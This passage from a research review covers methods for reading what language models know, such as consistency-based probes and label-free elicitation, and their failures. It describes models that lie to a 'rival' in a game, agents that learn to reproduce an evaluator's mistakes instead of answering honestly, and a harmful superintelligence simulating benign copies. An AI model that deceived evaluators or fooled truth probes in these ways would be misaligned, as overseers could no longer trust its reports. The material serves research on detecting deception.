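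Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the implied-opinion result on any of the three models they tried. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate for companies even with ordinary normalisation. A few were near chance, but none consistently gave Alice's wrong answers. PCA was 100% accurate for companies with the modified prompt. They thought the most likely reason was model size, since Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral-7B and might represent Alice's bias more clearly. That is plausible, but the original finding comes from a single model.

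One result from the failed replication favors CCS. When Laurito and colleagues asked the models directly, the modified prompt did change their answers. Accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, label-free probes therefore recovered the correct topic while the model's output followed Alice's opinion. CCS was meant to expose this kind of gap between output and internal information, though here the model was completing a sentence about what Alice says, which is not deception.

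### Newer methods and harder tests

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to the critique with a different kind of method, internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a good set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. The score for a set of labels is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can predict each label from all the other labeled examples, and α sets how much this counts toward the score. Contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

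On TruthfulQA this gave 90.9% accuracy, against 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on correct labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 67.0% and 78.1%. But any single concept that the model can easily infer from examples can score well, and it may not be the concept the user wants.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with their own method. They built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one as better. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, their method did no better than random guessing. They had designed the task to be impossible, since the prompt asked only which poem was better and didn't mention the preference for the sun. The result therefore does not show what happens when the prompt specifies the wanted concept.

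Canavan and colleagues tested that case in their 2026 study, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried direct questions and a method related to Wen's that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels the examples in its own prompt. They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labelled easy cases in the hope that it will work on harder ones. The easy cases here were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

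Their first test gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and asked which was better. One of the two, chosen at random, also had a distracting feature:

| Distractor | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | A fall of more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
| Unusual punctuation | Within 5 points for most methods |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points for most methods |

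Canavan and colleagues suggest that a distractor has to be salient to do much damage, though they did not measure salience separately. A professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, would also normally be evidence about which solution is right, which may explain part of the difference.

The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better. When it asked whether the statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched leaning better than correctness. The result was similar for online comments. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the answers from all but one of the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Easy-to-hard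 probes, which use a small number of reliable labels from a different task, failed in both cases.

Some distractors were unplanned. Canavan and colleagues report that features such as answer length lowered accuracy when the task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. In a mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions, some label-free methods learned to tell the two topics apart. The relabeling method ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

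CCS also has difficulty when one answer is correct more often than the other, because normalisation can then remove some of the information about truth. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that performance on IMDb fell considerably when 80% of the questions had the same correct answer. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did badly on GSM8K when every training solution was right, but not when every one was wrong.

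Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, hoping that at least some would track the right concept. They weighted each one either by its agreement with the rest or by its accuracy on the easy labeled cases. Combinations of principal components were the only methods that avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR, but they still tracked toxicity in the online comments. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help CCS or PCA ignore the professor's opinion. On a new task without labels, a user could not tell whether either remedy had worked.

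## Telling a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's

Even if label-free methods learn to ignore distractors like "banana", Farquhar and colleagues think a harder problem will remain, because language models also represent the beliefs of the people and other agents whose words they predict.

### Why consistency checks let other agents' beliefs through

A model that predicts text from the internet has good reason to represent what the writers believe. Farquhar and colleagues mention political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people. Suppose that a model represents both its own view of the solar system and the view that Aristotle would have expressed. With invented probabilities, the two might look like this:

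| | Model's own belief | Simulated Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| "The Earth orbits the Sun" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Consistency loss | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence loss | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

CCS has no basis for preferring one column to the other. Stricter checks would not help much, since a well-simulated Aristotle would also reason coherently about the Moon and the planets. This argument is stronger than Levinstein and Herrmann's, which used the artificial property "true and commonly believed". That property breaks some laws of probability and may not help a model predict text. Representing a coherent character's beliefs does help, and those beliefs obey the laws of probability.

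Strict consistency checks might exclude some simulated characters, since real people are often inconsistent. But Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that an advanced model's own beliefs would be fully coherent, so the checks might exclude those too.

The simulated agents could also be AIs. In their companion post, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI with harmful aims would probably have a very good model of a superintelligent AI with benign ones. It might also represent a near-copy of itself that is wrong about exactly the point in question, since, they note, imagining the world in which one is mistaken is an important way of reasoning. A search for knowledge, even superhuman knowledge, could then return the near-copy's beliefs. To avoid this, the search would need to look for a property that only the agent's own knowledge has. The researchers find it moderately plausible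 that such a property exists, but they looked for one for some time without success.

### Whether researchers could check the candidates one by one

Collin Burns, lead author of the CCS paper, had anticipated part of this problem and thought it solvable. He argued that a model needs only a few truth-like features at a time, such as whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true. It would gain little from tracking whether Bill Gates would believe the statement, unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could find one feature that passes the consistency test, then look for others uncorrelated with it until they had them all. Burns expected the list to be short, but even with 1,024 candidates, ten more yes/no distinctions would be enough to identify the right one.

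It might be possible to make some of those distinctions without labels. On a question that only a superhuman model could answer, a feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list would be short. A network can store more features than its activation vector has numbers by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it could let a model represent many simulated agents. Some features may also appear only with certain prompts, so a list made with one prompt could omit the model's own knowledge. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their reasons are conceptual and that they have no solid evidence against Burns's hypothesis.

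Their other objection is that, even if the list is short, nobody has a test that tells which candidate is the model's own. Burns's test with superhuman questions would exclude a simulated human but not a simulated superhuman AI, which would be just as confident as the model itself. Burns had considered this case and guessed, in a rough sketch, that one could tell from a simulated liar's own features when it was lying.

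Farquhar and colleagues also see a problem with looking only for a feature that predicts the world correctly, whether or not it represents the model's own beliefs. They argue that the simulated agents may disagree about important predictions, and that the few facts people can check may not be enough to tell which agent is right.

### Whether a base model has knowledge of its own

A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues objected that they had looked for a model's own knowledge in a model that has none. Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. The commenter argued that such a model only simulates the processes by which people produce text, so every feature in it belongs to a simulated human. The nearest thing to latent knowledge would be a kind of pooled human opinion, which the model computes first and then adjusts to suit the simulated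 speaker. The commenter suggested looking for it about halfway through the network.

The commenter later withdrew the word "average". A large enough model could discover a fact that nobody had written down, if the fact helped it to predict text. This weakens the objection. Farquhar and colleagues define knowledge as information that produces successful predictions, and a base model can have such information without it belonging to any simulated character.

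Farquhar replied that the team had chosen Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons, and accepted that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation. The team had originally planned to study how coherent beliefs develop as training turns a model into an agent, but ran into the problems with CCS first. Farquhar still expected agents built on language models to contain simulated knowledge. The commenter doubted that even an assistant contains a single agent with one set of beliefs, and suggested that it might instead have a range of characters, some of which appear only in unusual circumstances. If so, researchers working on ELK would first have to decide whose knowledge to elicit.

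### The evidence that CCS finds characters' beliefs

The experiments offer only limited support for this part of the critique. Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the probes in the first "Alice" experiment may have detected only whether two words matched. The experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice avoids this problem, but the result appeared in only one model.

The team also ran a more direct test, which failed. Farquhar and colleagues built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS would find the beliefs of people who hold that stance. They mostly got probes that were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. They list five possible reasons:

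- The hypothesis was wrong.
- Chinchilla, a model from March 2022, was too weak to notice the pattern (moderately likely).
- The code had a bug (moderately likely).
- CCS had not found robust directions at all (likely).
- The probes did not carry over from the training statements to the ones used to interpret them. This definitely happened and may explain the whole result.

After this failure, the researchers still put the probability that their hypothesis was correct at about 90–95%, except for one, who put it at 75%. They say this is lower than before the experiment. Confidence that high after a failed test must come mainly from the conceptual argument.

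### What the researchers concluded

In a poll of five of the six authors, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly in putting alignment strategies into practice. They were 70% confident that the same is true of consistency-based unsupervised methods in general, which leaves considerable room for a better method.

The DeepMind researchers reach different conclusions about two versions of ELK. In the worst case, a method must work however training shapes the model. They consider methods like CCS unpromising here, but Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, so this conclusion depends little on the new experiments. In the average case, a method need only work on the kinds of model that training usually produces. Here they conclude that CCS provides no positive evidence that later methods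 will succeed, which is a weaker claim than saying it provides evidence that they will fail. They do expect simulated beliefs to cause trouble in the average case too. Their overall view of ELK returned to what it was before CCS. They rated a full solution between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and mostly agreed that partial solutions are hard but possible.

They ask anyone who proposes a method based on properties of knowledge to show at least two things. The features it finds should not also be associated with properties other than knowledge, and they should reflect what this particular agent knows rather than knowledge in general. They also name three findings that would substantially change their minds:

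- a demonstration, from the model's internal mechanisms, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to identify the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered

The last item is close to the center of the DeepMind researchers' disagreement with the creators of CCS. A probe can agree with human labels most of the time because it detects the model's own knowledge or because it detects the knowledge of some well-informed character, and the DeepMind researchers see no evidence that CCS detects the model's own. Varma favored working on the first item by studying a network's internal mechanisms for structural differences between truth and other features. The researchers disagreed about how tractable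 any of this work is.

### Whether models believe what they say in character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) bears on the first of those findings. The researchers had models play historical figures and checked whether a truth probe's scores followed the character's beliefs. They wrote false statements that each person would have believed and matched them with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the believed statements was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The probe was a linear classifier trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, with its scale set so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, played 15 characters.

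Prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers each changed what the model said but barely changed what the probe read. With a prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. Two stronger interventions had more effect. One was a longer character-training procedure, which also trains the model on descriptions it writes of itself as the character. The other was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more broadly. The researchers also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim:

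| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. In the first row, the model often withdrew the claim while staying in character, so dropping the role does not fully explain the low figure.

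These results count against the most pessimistic form of the simulated-beliefs argument. In ordinary role-play, the character's opinions hardly changed the model's representation of the facts. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separates the falsehoods a character would endorse from those it would reject, and it was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But every method of inducing a character left the falsehoods the character would believe with somewhat higher truth scores than the matched falsehoods.

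But the critique also predicts a second direction. Sturgeon and colleagues found the truth direction using labeled, plain factual statements, so their results do not show which direction a label-free method would choose when the prompt makes the character salient. Because educated people today also know the answers to all the questions, a probe for what a modern person believes would have scored much the same as a probe for what the model knows. The study therefore separates Darwin's beliefs from the modern consensus, but ELK requires separating that consensus from the model's own knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

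The stronger interventions make "the model's own knowledge" harder to identify. After the longer character training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine of only about 0.58 between the old and new directions. A probe fitted before such training may no longer measure the same thing afterwards.

### Correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

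If label-free methods can't identify the model's knowledge, developers might train a model to answer honestly and reward it only for correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that this can fail. They describe the AI and its surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. If the AI observes o and somebody asks about a fact Y, the answer y is honest when

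Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′

An honest answer is the AI's best guess, based on the probabilities in its own model of the world, so it may be false. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its evaluator would think most likely. This generalises Christiano and colleagues' "human simulator" to any system that grades answers.

Both main theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which earn as much reward as possible under every change in circumstances that the model covers. The first theorem applies when the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern. In that case, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because reproducing the mistakes earns more reward than honesty.

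The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training procedure does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. The procedure may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels. The simulator and the honest agent differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

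The proofs assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes. The first theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects only its reward, and the theorem holds for "almost all" environments of this kind. These assumptions mostly make ELK easier, since a real AI might use concepts that people lack.

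The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't give a probability of failure. Real training procedures favor some solutions over others, for instance based on their complexity. Whether these biases favor honesty is unknown, and Farquhar and colleagues had the same doubt about the biases that determine which probe CCS finds. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the AI's behavior. A method that reads activations could avoid this limit by giving developers a reason to prefer one agent over another, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. They offer no solution, but their result explains why a working version of CCS would be valuable.

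### Labels help only where they separate the explanations

A probe trained with labels reads activations, so the theorem does not rule it out, but the labels can still leave two explanations open. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival:

| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
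|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On the ally trials, the two columns on the right are identical, so a probe trained on these trials to detect the truth is the same as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0. Guessing gives 0.5. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards lied to rivals every time. At its last layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on labeled trials of both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

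The reversal does not always happen. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both scored perfectly on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. High accuracy in honest settings is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will behave when a model lies.

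The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. A more serious problem is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial could still reach 1.000 in the deeper layers, but no model in that version deceived rivals reliably. The remedy also needs labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

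Truth can also coincide with the model's opinion of its own answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. To separate the two, Lu compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher. Lu trained probes on correctness labels in one subject and tested them on the other. For all four models and in both directions, the probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. The test used only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident self-judgements, so it does not show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict.

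This is a failure for someone who wants to check facts, but it is harder to interpret for ELK, because the model may believe a wrong answer that it endorses, and a probe for the model's knowledge should track what the model believes. However, Lu measured self-judgement by asking the model for a yes or no, and a model that misreports what it knows could also misreport this judgement.
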